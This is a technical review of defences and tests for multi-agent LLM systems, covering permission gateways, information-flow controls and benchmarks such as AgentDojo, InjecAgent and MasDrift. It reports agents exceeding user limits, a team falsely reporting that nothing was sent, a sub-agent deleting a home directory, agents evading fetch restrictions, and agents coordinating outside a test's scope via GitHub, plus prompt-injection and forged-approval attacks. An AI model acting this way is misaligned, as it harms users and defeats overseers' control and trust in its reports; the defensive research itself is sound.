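InjecAgent, a public benchmark, has 1,054 cases in which hostile text contains instructions for an agent to steal data or do direct harm. Muruaga checked whether the gateway would block the attacker's tool call if an agent made it, without running a model on the cases. Every attack therefore counts as a success when there are no restrictions.

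| Combination rules | Data stealing (544 cases) | Direct harm (510 cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One pair missing | 39.9% | 82.0% | 60.2% |
| Complete | 0% | 60.4% | 29.2% |

Direct harm remained at 60.4% because many of these attacks need only one action of a permitted type. If an agent may make payments, paying the wrong person breaks no combination rule. Stopping that payment requires checking the recipient or amount, like the argument checks in single-agent filters. The combination rules also need to be complete, since leaving out one pair let through two-fifths of the data-stealing attacks (middle row).

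In a second test, on the AgentDojo benchmark, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, to imitate a model that an attacker fully controls. With the gateway, no attempt to send data or money out succeeded in any of the four domains, while 75–100% succeeded without it. Across all 609 combinations of task and attack, 18 attacks succeeded. Fourteen of these used the same type of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event.

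The other four were file deletions in the office-work domain, where no rule forbade reading and then deleting. The rules for that domain had a coverage score of 100%, but the score measures only the outcomes the operator thought to list, so it is weak evidence that the rules are complete.

#### Results on delegation and legitimate work

InjecAgent and AgentDojo test single agents, so they provide little evidence about delegation. To test delegation, Muruaga wrote 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, including attempts to widen permissions, exhaust budgets and spread a forbidden combination across several agents. The gateway gave the expected answer in all 99. These are scripted tests of whether the software follows its specification, and no live team of agents took part.

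Muruaga also proves that the resources an agent can reach never increase from one step of a delegation chain to the next. Muruaga infers that a compromised sub-agent can do no more damage than its own position allows, but this holds only for the sub-agent's own actions. The sub-agent also returns results to the orchestrator, which has wider permissions and might follow hostile instructions in those results. In Miller's terms, the theorem limits the sub-agent's permissions but not its authority. It is safer to assume that the damage could extend to everything covered by the user's original grant.

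Across 949 combinations of task and attack on AgentDojo, the protection lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on user tasks by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when it simulated a person approving them. In the banking domain, success fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them. In a matched comparison, Progent, a filter for single agents, also stopped every attack, and its task success was within two points of APC's. The reason to use APC is therefore its handling of delegation and combinations across agents, for which there is less evidence.

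The gateway's memory also ends with the session. If a record is read in one session and sent in another, the gateway allows both actions, as Muruaga acknowledges. An agent that keeps notes between sessions could leak a record this way without anyone intending it.

### Mandatory access control with SEAgent

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* presents SEAgent, a system that tracks where information came from. It uses mandatory access control, in which fixed rules apply to every agent and no agent can waive them.

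The paper first defines privilege escalation. For a user's request q, let T(q) be the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil it, including tool calls and messages between agents, with all their details. An agent escalates its privileges if it takes any action outside T(q). By this definition, the lock agent escalates when it opens the door during a web search, even though it has permission to open doors. The search agent also escalates when it sends the request to open the door.

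No software can apply this definition directly, because T(q) is rarely known in advance. SEAgent approximates it with labels and rules. Each tool has five labels:

| Label | Possible values |
|---|---|
| What it acts on | Local, external or physical |
| Type of action | Read, write or execute |
| Sensitivity | Low, moderate or high |
| Integrity of its results | Trusted or unfiltered |
| Privacy of its results | General or personal |

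Each agent has an integrity label, and each database that agents search for background material has integrity and privacy labels. In the evaluation, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them.

Before a tool runs, SEAgent looks for forbidden paths in its graph of the calls and messages so far. Four rules made up the policy in the tests:

- Unfiltered results from an external tool may not lead to a write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity.
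- Highly sensitive personal data may not lead to a call to the email tool.
- Unfiltered database content may not lead to any tool above low sensitivity.
- An unverified agent may not cause a call to any tool above low sensitivity, directly or through other agents.

The last rule stops the attack on the door lock because the graph contains a path from the unverified search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool. The rule applies even though the lock agent is trusted.

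SEAgent blocked every attack in AgentDojo, where 39.1% succeeded against an unprotected agent, and every attack in an extended version of InjecAgent. On API-Bank, a benchmark of ordinary tasks, it raised two false alarms, both after an agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labeled unfiltered. It matched or beat the unprotected agent on tasks with one tool or at least three. On tasks with two tools, the share of correct calls fell from 79.3% to 71.3%.

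The evidence for groups of agents is much weaker. For the defense against confused deputies, it comes from the door-lock case study, because the researchers found no large benchmark to use. They also ran a team of five agents on mortgage tasks, where overall success rose from 52.5% to 63.1%, and a team of nine on travel tasks, where it rose from 72.0% to 74.2%. But they left the labels and rules out of these runs, so the figures don't show how much legitimate teamwork the rules would block.

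### How the two systems compare

| | APC (*Bounded Agents*) | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| What must be trustworthy | Gateway, identity service, signed policy, approvals, log | Tools, labels, the software that checks paths |
| Agents that may be hostile | Any one agent in the chain | Unverified third-party agents, or any agent that reads hostile text |
| Policy work | 3–9 pairs and up to 8 sequences per domain, types for tools, declared intent | Five labels per tool, labels for agents and databases, four general rules |
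| If no rule applies | Denies any action outside the agent's permissions | Allows the action |
| Main gaps | Separate sessions, harmful details in a permitted action | Flows missing from the graph, ways out that no rule names |

Muruaga compared the two on InjecAgent with a simulated version of SEAgent, which let through 1.7% of data-stealing attacks and 59.2% of direct-harm attacks. These rates are a poor guide to the real system because the simulation blocked only flows of sensitive data to outside destinations. It left out the rule against external content triggering sensitive actions, which deals with direct harm.

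In the company's case, both systems can stop M from mailing a record that R has read and sent to it in a message, but they do so differently. SEAgent follows the path from the database through R to M's email tool, while APC only needs to detect that one agent has read the record and another is trying to send email. Both would also block the monthly summary unless the operator made an exception.

If R leaves the record in the drafts folder, APC's rule still works. SEAgent's graph gives every tool call its own node but doesn't link writing a file to later reading it, so the path through the folder is missing. The operator would have to label the tool that reads the folder as a source of highly sensitive personal data. If R instead sends the record to the code agent, which has a network connection, SEAgent would allow the leak by default. None of its four rules applies, because the one about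 personal data covers only the email tool. A rule covering every tool that can send data outside the company would block this leak.

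## Testing whether agents get around a restriction through other agents

Calculation can show what a team could still do after a removal, but not how often its agents do it. An operator can measure that by running the real agents on realistic tasks, which may also expose routes missing from the lists. Testing only the restricted team is not enough, because agents that never leak a record may never have had a reason to.

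### Four conditions

Suppose the company has taken external mail away from the records agent, R, and wants to know whether customer records can still get out. The tester fills the database with decoy records, replaces outside addresses with test inboxes, and runs the same tasks under four conditions:

| Condition | What the tester learns |
|---|---|
| R alone, after the removal | Whether R can still leak a record by itself, perhaps with another tool |
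| Full team, after the removal | Whether the agents leak records together |
| Full team, after the removal, with the channel between R and the mail agent, M, cut | Whether the leaks depend on that channel |
| Full team, before the removal | Whether these tasks ever produce a leak, and how much the removal helped |

In a hypothetical test, records leak in 12% of runs before the removal, in none with R alone, in 9% with the full team, and in 1% with the channel cut. The removal has worked on R but barely reduced the company's risk, since most leaks now go through M. The remaining 1% must come through another route, such as the drafts folder. If R alone had leaked records in 9% of runs, the operator should check whether R is using a substitute tool before worrying about M. If the team had never leaked a record before the removal, finding no leaks afterwards would not show whether the removal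 worked.

The prompts, models and tasks should stay the same across all four conditions. Cutting a channel can also prevent leaks just by stopping work, so the tester should record whether the monthly summary still went out.

The team includes any agents that its members can start. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a variant of the confused deputy problem in which an agent without a permission configures and launches a second agent to act for it. It also points out that withdrawing a permission during a long task must interrupt agents that are already working, so it is worth making the removal halfway through some runs.

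Ordinary tasks show how often a leak happens in normal use. The tester can also tell the agents to get a decoy record out during the sealed test, to see whether they can cause a leak when they try. The tester should report the two results separately.

### Counting what happened

The tester should count a failure whenever a decoy record reaches an outside inbox, regardless of what the agents wrote. Counting refusals instead would be unreliable, because one agent may refuse a request that another carries out.

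Counting mistakes by a single agent can be just as misleading. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a team in which a validator approves actions and an executor carries them out. In one condition, they replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals. Every unsafe action went ahead when the executor relied on the validator alone, and none did when software also checked each action against a separate policy. The validator's review failed in 100% of trials with or without the policy check, so a score based on the validator would have missed the difference.

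An agent's own account of what it did is no more reliable. In one run of the benchmark *MasDrift*, a user asked a team to prepare a child's immunization record for a nurse to review before anything went to the school. Two agents sent the record to the school, but the team's final answer said that nothing had been sent. Asking a model beforehand what it thinks of an action doesn't establish whether it will take that action, either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 frequently carried out attacks in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

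Blocked attempts deserve a separate count. They are not leaks, but they show how much the company is relying on whatever blocked them.

### What a clean result supports

If a leak has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

With no leaks in 300 runs, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is 0.99%. A true rate of 1% would produce no leaks in 300 runs about one time in 20. If the company runs 1,000 such tasks a day, the result is compatible with nearly ten leaks a day. Reducing the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a leak.

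The bound applies only to the scenarios in the test, or to tasks drawn from the same mix. If none of the 300 runs included an urgent request from an outside auditor, the bound doesn't cover such requests.

Repeating the same task many times adds less information than the formula assumes. Safin and colleagues ran 24 unsafe tasks with three random seeds each, or 72 trials per attack. A clean result would put the bound at 4.1% if all 72 trials were independent, but at 11.7% if the repeats added nothing and only the 24 tasks counted. With a fixed budget, testing more tasks is usually better than repeating the same ones.

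Tests like this are very unlikely to catch rare failures. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's monitoring found sub-agents escalating permissions in under 0.01% of completions. A 300-run test would have only about a 3% chance of catching an event that occurred in one run out of 10,000. Logs from normal operation are a better place to look for events this rare.

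### How ordinary teamwork breaks a user's limits

The best evidence about teams comes from *MasDrift*, published in August 2026. Its 600 office tasks involve no attacker, hostile text or collusion. Each task requires some preparatory work and forbids other actions until the user approves them. In one task, the agents must check pending vendor payments and draft a batch for approval, but may not issue a payment or post anything to the ledger. On average, a task has about four required steps and three actions that need approval.

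The agents have the tools for the reserved actions throughout and are limited only by an instruction, so *MasDrift* cannot show whether removing an ability works. It does show how readily agents take an action that the user has withheld when another agent hands them the task. R would depend on M's readiness to do the same.

The benchmark compares a single agent with two kinds of team. In a peer network, any agent can hand work to any other. In a supervisor tree, one to three levels of supervisors divide the task among workers at the bottom. A program checks the tool logs for reserved actions that took effect. The figures below are averages over five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.7 Plus, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol), and every agent in a team used the same model.

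| Structure | Agents | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorized action | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 85.1% | 0.4% | 0.0–1.0% |
| Peer network | 2 | 87.0% | 0.8% | 0.0–2.3% |
| Peer network | 4 | 86.3% | 0.8% | 0.2–1.5% |
| Peer network | 8 | 85.7% | 0.6% | 0.0–1.2% |
| Tree, one level of supervisors | 3 | 93.9% | 2.7% | 0.0–6.0% |
| Tree, two levels | 7 | 98.1% | 11.7% | 1.5–19.3% |
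| Tree, three levels | 15 | 98.6% | 19.8% | 1.0–33.5% |

Trees finished more of the work but broke the user's limits far more often. The third level of supervisors was a particularly poor tradeoff, since it raised completion by half a point and unauthorized actions by eight.

The number of workers does not explain this, because the largest tree and the largest peer network both have eight. Trees make many more tool calls, about 69 per run with three levels against 10 for eight peers, so they have more chances to take a reserved action. But even per call, the agents in the largest tree took reserved actions about nine times as often as the eight peers.

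*MasDrift* attributes the gap to restatement. The peer that receives the user's request works from it directly, while a worker in a tree knows only what its supervisors pass down. In the run with the immunization record, for example, the top supervisor stated the limit correctly, but a team supervisor forwarded an empty message, and both workers under that team supervisor sent the record to the school. In the other branch, where the limit arrived intact, the work stopped at the draft and a worker asked the user. The test software forwards only the sender's last message, so a better handoff mechanism might have prevented this failure.

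Lost limits cannot explain all of the violations, though. A language model judged whether the user's limit had reached the agents that acted. For Gemini 3.1 Pro in three-level trees, the judge found the limit weakened or missing in 1.0% of runs, yet 23.0% of runs contained an unauthorized action. The judge caught 83% of the known losses in a validation set, so missed cases are unlikely to account for the difference. Most of these violations apparently came from agents that had received the limit and acted anyway, so passing limits along more carefully would not have prevented them.

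GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite problem. In three-level trees it lost the limit in 50.5% of runs but took a reserved action in only 1.0%. Its workers were cautious enough to hold back without being told. This protection disappeared when the researchers kept Sol as the lead and used the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano for all the other agents:

| Team (average over four tree structures) | Limit weakened or missing | Tasks with an unauthorized action |
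|---|---|---|
| All GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| All GPT-5.4 Nano | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| Sol as lead, Nano for the rest | 50.9% | 24.9% |

The mixed team did worse than a team made up entirely of either model, because it combined a lead that dropped limits with workers that needed them. Companies have a reason to build such teams, since a strong lead with cheap workers costs less. Testing Sol and Nano separately would not have revealed this problem.

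Assigning a worker to check compliance did not help on average. In one version of the two-level tree, the four workers were assigned to research, execution, quality assurance and compliance. Unauthorized actions occurred in 12.6% of that version's tasks, compared with 11.7% for the generic version. The compliance worker was assigned to point out oversteps but could not block another worker's call.

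Some of the gap between structures may come from the prompts. The single agent was told that it was responsible for "staying within what the user asked for", while workers in trees were told to complete their assignment from end to end using all the relevant tools, although also to stay within its scope. Each combination of task, structure and model was also run only once, and Sol's percentages fit 200 tasks per structure rather than the stated 600. These problems probably don't explain all of a difference as large as 0.6% against 19.8%, but small differences between cells in the table mean little.

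The low rate for single agents may also be specific to these tasks. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 models working alone on 648 samples and found that they persistently exceeded their authorization, most often by collecting more data than they needed. More capable models were not reliably better at staying within bounds. A tester who doesn't also run R alone could easily attribute a violation to the team that R would have committed anyway.

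*MasDrift* also describes a real accident from July 2026. A user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the accident to an agent that had full file-system access the request had not authorized.

### Trust between agents and leaked information

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) studied how trust between agents affects what they tell one another. One agent, the custodian, held sensitive information, and another, the seeker, wanted help with a task. For example, a project manager preparing a budget needs the team's total payroll but not anyone's individual salary. The researchers set the custodian's trust in the seeker to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and measured how often the custodian disclosed more than the task required. They ran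 1,488 conversations across 19 invented scenarios.

These are the average rates of excessive disclosure in one agent framework, AgentScope:

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

The agents also completed more tasks at higher trust, so an operator cannot simply set trust as low as possible. At the lowest trust setting, DeepSeek disclosed too much in 12% of conversations in the AgentScope framework, 26% in LangGraph and 38% in AutoGen. Urgent or out-of-scope requests led to excessive disclosure 41% of the time, about twice the rate for impersonation attacks, perhaps because impersonation was easier to recognize.

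The effect of trust is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Besides changing a phrase in the prompt, the trust setting adjusted how strict the disclosure checks were and how much detail the custodian gave, so part of the increase was built into the experiment. The scoring was also strict, counting any sensitive information disclosed as excessive. In one scenario, a warehouse is on fire and the manager must decide whether to give an employee the password. Many people would consider sharing it reasonable.

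The study is best treated as an early result, because Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024 and the agents had no tools, network access or memory of earlier conversations. The study also had only 1,488 conversations, or about four for each reported combination of scenario, trust level, model and framework. A useful repeat would use current models, keep the disclosure checks fixed and change only what the custodian is told about the seeker. For the company, R would be the custodian and M the seeker, and the test would count decoy records that reached M but weren't needed for the summary.

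### Attackers who work through one agent to reach another

In *MasDrift*, agents help one another exceed the user's limits without anyone intending it. An attacker can also cause agents to do this, as in the earlier door-lock case. In a 2025 red-team study, Lupinacci and colleagues reported that some models refused a malicious command from a user but carried it out when a peer agent requested it. In red-team work the same year, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a hijacked coding agent could loosen another coding agent's settings.

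*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* offers a plausible reason: developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a prompt. But agents don't always accept false claims of authority. In another condition of the experiment by Safin and colleagues, a document contained a forged statement that someone had already approved the action. The validator, running the open model Gemma 4 31B, approved none of the unsafe tasks, even with the policy check switched off. The forged approvals also led it to reject 59% of the legitimate tasks.

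Plenty of evidence shows that induced misuse is possible, but much less shows how often it gets around the removal of a particular ability. Most demonstrations start with an attack that the researchers designed to work, and few compare the same team before and after an agent loses a permission. Running the four conditions with a hostile document among the inputs would provide that evidence for a given system.

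### Agents that choose to cooperate

There is little evidence of agents deliberately cooperating to get around a limit, and the clearest case came about by accident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing several models on a cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took actions outside the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5.

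Most of this behavior involved one agent acting alone, but one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. GitHub served as a channel between the runs, although AISI had not set one up.

This shows that agents can start cooperating without an operator arranging it, but not how often they would do so to recover a removed ability, since nobody had removed one. If one run can leave something behind for the next, the runs are not independent, and the 3/n bound no longer holds. Each run should therefore start from a clean copy of the system, with no access to places where earlier agents could have left messages. AISI (2026) has since concluded that test environments must prevent harm even when models misbehave.

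Reports of single agents evading restrictions are more common. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. These cases show that an agent may look for another route instead of stopping, which is a good reason to include the condition with R alone. No second agent supplied the missing ability, so the cases are not evidence about coalitions.

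### When to test again

Changing any agent's model, including to a cheaper one, calls for a new test. The mixed team in *MasDrift* kept its lead agent and still went from 1.0% to 24.9%. A new version of the same model also counts as a change. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable.

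The operator should also repeat the test after changing the team's structure, its handoff software, or the instructions that agents receive about one another. Even an agent added to help can have side effects. Safin and colleagues added an observer that removed forged approvals before the validator saw them. With the policy check on, the share of legitimate tasks wrongly blocked fell from 49% to 7%, but the validator approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, up from none. The policy check still stopped every unsafe task.

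New tools, accounts, shared folders and memory stores can each give agents a way around the restriction that did not exist during the last test. Removing a permission from an agent outside the coalition can do the same if that agent used it to stop the others. After a small change, the operator can first test the full team under the new settings, since a leak there is enough to show a problem. The other three conditions then help to find the cause. If the full team does not leak, the operator still needs to rerun the test with the removed ability restored, to check that the tasks can still produce a leak with the new model or structure.

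## Measuring how much legitimate joint work survives

An operator who has removed an ability needs to know how much legitimate work the agents can still finish, because a team that does nothing passes every test for leaks. Resiliency policies check whether the remaining agents have the permissions a task needs, but agents with those permissions can still fail at the task.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *WeClawArena*, provide data that show how misleading a count of harms can be on its own. They built 124 tasks in which several people's agents must cooperate, although each agent can see only its owner's files, records and tools. In one kind of task, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiate a price that a third agent must approve. Every task has one version without an attacker and four versions with one. The 3,743 attacked runs that a judge could assess ended as follows:

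| | Task completed | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| No harm from the attack | 640 (17%) | 1,951 (52%) |
| Harm from the attack | 117 (3%) | 1,035 (28%) |

The agents avoided harm in 69% of these runs, but they failed the task in three-quarters of the runs without harm. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, completing 61% of tasks without an attacker and 47% with one, and 3% of attacks on it caused harm. Qwen3 32B completed 21% without an attacker and 8% with one, and 40% of attacks on it caused harm. Some attacks aimed to stop the work, so some of the overlap between harm and failure is by design. A language model judged whether harm had occurred, and a second model's judgments mostly matched.

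### Scoring a prohibited use and a required use together

*Deny Without Disabling* proposes a way to score both sides at once, called authorization-paired evaluation. Each test case combines a prohibited use of some information with an authorized use that the task requires. D is 1 if the prohibited use goes ahead and 0 if it does not. A is 1 if the agents complete the authorized use and 0 if they do not. The score for the case is

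C = (1 − D)A.

Suppose the company's records agent, R, produces two files that look alike. One is the approved summary for the directors, and the other is an extract of customer records that must stay inside the company. The mail agent, M, receives a request to send each of them. There are four possible outcomes:

| What M sends | D | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither file | 0 | 0 | 0 |
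| Both files | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The extract only | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A tester should calculate C for each case before averaging. If a filter blocks both files in half the cases and allows both in the other half, D and A each average 50%. Putting those averages into the formula would give a C of 25%, even though the filter never got a case right.

A pair can also be a single action that the tester runs twice, once when the policy allows it and once when the policy forbids it. A program that has no access to the policy gives the same result both times, so it always scores zero.

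Neither kind of pair covers the rest of the job, such as writing the summary well, so the researchers record that separately. Another benchmark, *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), fails a pair if the agent does harm while completing the authorized work. It also counts separately the runs in which the agent refuses or defers authorized work. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) gives no credit for safety when the evidence is missing, so a run with a broken log cannot count as safe.

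### Reviewing the whole record instead of its parts

The main experiment in *Deny Without Disabling* splits a protected record among agents. In one example, three agents hold six, five and five fields of a 16-field incident report, and a coordinator proposes sending the whole report to a support team. The researchers recorded such proposals and replayed them under two kinds of review. Local review checked whether any single agent's contribution contained the complete record, while global review checked all the contributions together.

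| Review | Prohibited actions that went ahead | Authorized actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 413 of 480 | 459 of 480 |
| Global | 0 of 480 | 459 of 480 |

Global review stopped every prohibited action without blocking any authorized ones. Local review, which looks at each contribution separately, failed because no single contribution contained the complete record, and the software allowed any action whose record it could not identify. Changing this default would not have solved the problem, because blocking those actions would have stopped the authorized ones along with the prohibited ones.

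The proposed control system, FlowReview, has three parts:

1. **Object resolution** identifies which protected record the agents' combined information makes up.
2. **Permission ranking** decides which proposed use of that record the policy allows.
3. **Enforcement** compares the chosen action with the policy, using an ordinary program that controls the only way to carry the action out. The program checks the record, operation, destination, acting party and policy version.

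To see what each part adds, the researchers put a prohibited value and an authorized value of the same type into each of 32 scenarios. An attacking model knew how the defense worked and could revise its attack after each failure. These are the results when it had up to 24 attempts, with ranges covering two kinds of attack:

| Control | Prohibited value released | Both halves correct |
|---|---|---|
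| Review by type of information | 11–12% | 0% |
| Review that knows each value and its permission | 2–3% | About 97% |
| The same, plus enforcement by a program | 0% | 99.5–99.7% |

Review by type withheld the prohibited value in most runs, but it never released the permitted value in those runs because it treated the two alike. A score based only on prohibited releases would have made it look fairly good. The full system handled both values correctly in 2,292 of 2,304 trials (99.5%), including runs with up to ten attempts, and never released a prohibited value.

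This is a strong result for values the software can recognize exactly, since the count covered only word-for-word releases. In a separate test with reformatted or reworded records, the researchers replaced exact matching with decoders designed for each kind of change. This reduced prohibited actions in 22 of 40 comparisons but increased them in eight. In one of those eight, the model left all 12 records in their original form, so exact matching caught every one and the decoder caught none. A company would need to run both checks to cover both original and altered records.

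### When the software cannot identify the record

Global review can also fail to identify a record when many agents hold small pieces of it. In the most extreme test, 15 workers shared the 16 fields. All the fields were still available, but in 19 of 168 cases their recorded origins were too poor to link them to the same record, and the software allowed all 19 prohibited actions. Every record remained identifiable when 16 agents took part but only four held any fields, so the number of agents was not the cause. Ten of the 19 failures came from a team made up entirely of Claude Haiku 4.5, so the rate depends heavily on the model.

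An operator has to decide in advance what the software should do in such cases:

| If the record is unidentified | Prohibited actions that go ahead | Authorized actions completed | Both halves correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the action | 19 of 168 | 168 of 168 | 149 of 168 |
| Block the action | 0 of 168 | 149 of 168 | 149 of 168 |

The first row reports the experiment, and the second is derived by applying the other rule to the same cases. C is 88.7% under both rules, so we can't use it to choose between them. If a leaked customer record does much more damage than a late summary, the software should block the action and ask a person. Allowing the action may be better for a draft that someone can easily withdraw.

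Strict checks can also block authorized work when nothing is missing. In another test, the policy changed while agents were working. Agents that reread the current policy completed all 120 authorized actions but took one wrong action in 240 runs. Adding a check of the policy version prevented the wrong action but cut completed authorized actions to 83. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how bad the wrong action would be. The paired score would count the drop in completed actions as a large loss.

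Agents did much worse when they had to write and combine the pieces themselves. Three workers each received part of a protected value and wrote their own messages, notes and handoffs, which another model then tried to combine. With global review, the agents completed only 15 of 60 authorized actions. With local review, only three of 60 prohibited actions went ahead. That would give local review a score of 95% on prohibited actions alone, but mostly because the agents were bad at assembling the value.

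Some of this work doesn't need a model. In a separate test, a model and an ordinary program each combined pieces that were complete and had been checked. The model completed 14 of 40 authorized actions, and the program completed all 40. No prohibited action went ahead in either case. The program needed to know the record's format in advance, which is reasonable to expect for a customer record but not for a free-form report.

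The same control can affect models differently. The researchers adapted tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark to instruct an agent to attempt both a legitimate task and a hostile action. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, enforcement reduced hostile actions from 21 of 24 to none, and task success rose from 9 to 21. Most of that rise came from the scoring, because the benchmark can fail a run for an extra action even if the agent does the legitimate task. In an exploratory test with Qwen3-32B, enforcement also reduced hostile actions from 20 of 32 to none, but task success fell from 15 to 6. On new tasks, Qwen's success was 11 of 32 with or without enforcement.

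### What dividing roles does to success

Splitting a task among agents with different permissions has costs even if nobody attacks them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, measured these with software and data tasks for a planner, an executor and a verifier. Each agent runs in a separate container, which gives it only these permissions:

| | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
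| Full requirements | Read | None | Read |
| Short brief | Read | Read | None |
| Project files | None | Read and change | Read |
| Commands | None | Run | None |
| Final verdict | None | None | Write |

No agent can read the full requirements, change the project and approve the result. The researchers compared this team with a single agent that had all these permissions, and with a single agent that could work on the project but not read the full requirements. The table shows the share of 90 tasks that six of the 13 models passed:

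| Model | One agent, all permissions | One agent, no full requirements | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.6% | 33.3% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.3% | 23.3% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.8% | 22.2% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 35.6% | 27.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2% | 31.1% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8% | 27.8% | 27.8% |

The teams seem to help the last three models a great deal, but those models did at least as well with a single agent that lacked the full requirements. Knowing less should not make an agent better at a task, so something probably went wrong in the runs with all permissions. The results for the first three models are more reliable, and for them dividing the roles changed success by −4.4 to +2.2 percentage points.

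In a larger comparison on 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, the team scored 0.5 points higher on average than the single agent, a difference that could easily be chance. The team scored 15.7 points higher on the fifth of tasks where the single agent did worst, and about 7 to 10 points lower on the three-fifths where the single agent did best. Part of this pattern is probably luck, since some tasks will have been in the bottom group because the single agent had an unlucky run, making the team look better by comparison.

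Kim and colleagues also compared enforced roles with roles that existed only in the agents' instructions. This is the closest test of how much performance teams lose when an ability is actually removed instead of just forbidden in the instructions. Teams passed 42.7% of runs with instructions alone and 40.5% with enforcement. The difference was not statistically significant, but each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so enforcement could still have lowered the pass rate by several points. The verifier tried to edit the executor's code 256 times with instructions alone and 72 times with enforcement, a difference that can't be seen in the pass rates. The enforced teams also had separate message histories, so the effect may not come from permissions alone.

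The verifier was a poor safeguard. It approved 49.4% of the failed submissions on which it gave a verdict, or 22.3% if runs without a verdict count as rejections. Removing it raised the average score by 5.5 points in the 155-task comparison. In one task, the verifier requested an unnecessary safeguard, and the executor broke a passing test while trying to add it. The verifier could read test results but not run tests, and letting it run them might help.

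People may not be better at judging whether the work is finished. In a small study, people who worked with two agents said the task was complete in 16 of 17 sessions, but the automatic grader passed only four. The grader may have been too strict, because the researchers could not fully reproduce its test environment, but a person's approval is still weak evidence that the work is finished.

Kim and colleagues propose a measure that an operator could adapt. It is the share of a single agent's lost performance that a team recovers:

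(team − restricted agent) / (unrestricted agent − restricted agent).

If R could deliver 90% of monthly summaries before losing external mail, none on its own afterwards, and 80% with M's help, the team would recover 80/90, or 89%, of the lost work. The ratio exceeds 1 when the team outscores the unrestricted agent. In one software-building task, the restricted agent scored 0.10, the unrestricted agent 0.45 and the team 1.00, which gives a ratio of 2.57, although the paper prints 2.00. The ratio is unreliable when the restriction barely changes the single agent's score, so the researchers leave out tasks where the difference between its unrestricted and restricted scores is 0.05 or less.

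### Longer work across departments

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company with 11 agents in six departments, including IT, human resources and engineering. Agents cannot see other departments' specialized tools, and the company's systems reject any call without a valid identity token. Each of the benchmark's 300 tasks requires agents from at least two departments.

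The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the tasks. On the 40 longest operational tasks, it completed 78% of the stages but only 50% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 42% of the stages and 5% of the tasks, often failing at the end when an agent had to send an email or schedule a meeting. Even good agents can produce this gap, because a task with three independent stages that each succeed 80% of the time will succeed only 51% of the time. An operator who tests each agent separately after removing an ability will therefore overestimate how much work the team can finish.

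Many failures happened when one agent passed work to another. Some agents never delegated a necessary step, while others delegated it without the file or text that the next agent needed. This differs from authorization drift, in which a task arrives without the user's limits. Agents also sometimes failed to find an existing record and created a new one, leaving the company's data wrong. Yu and colleagues did not test one agent with every permission, so their results show that work under divided permissions often fails, but not how much of the failure the division caused. *WeClawArena* has the same limitation.

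### From constructed tasks to everyday work

Constructed tasks help researchers find out why a control fails, because they can change one thing and keep the rest fixed. The replay experiment did this well, but it doesn't measure how often agents split records this way at work, since the researchers did the splitting. They also told the software in advance which records to protect and what the policy allowed. A company may instead have to decide whether a paragraph in a sales report reveals too much about a customer.

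The success rates are even harder to apply to other tasks. Yu and colleagues chose tasks that need several departments, and Kim and colleagues wrote many of theirs so that the executor lacked essential information. Many everyday tasks have neither feature. Some failures may also be grading errors, because 32 of the 90 tasks in the comparison across models had no known solution that the grader accepted. Better models will probably raise all these rates, though not necessarily by the same amount for single agents and teams.

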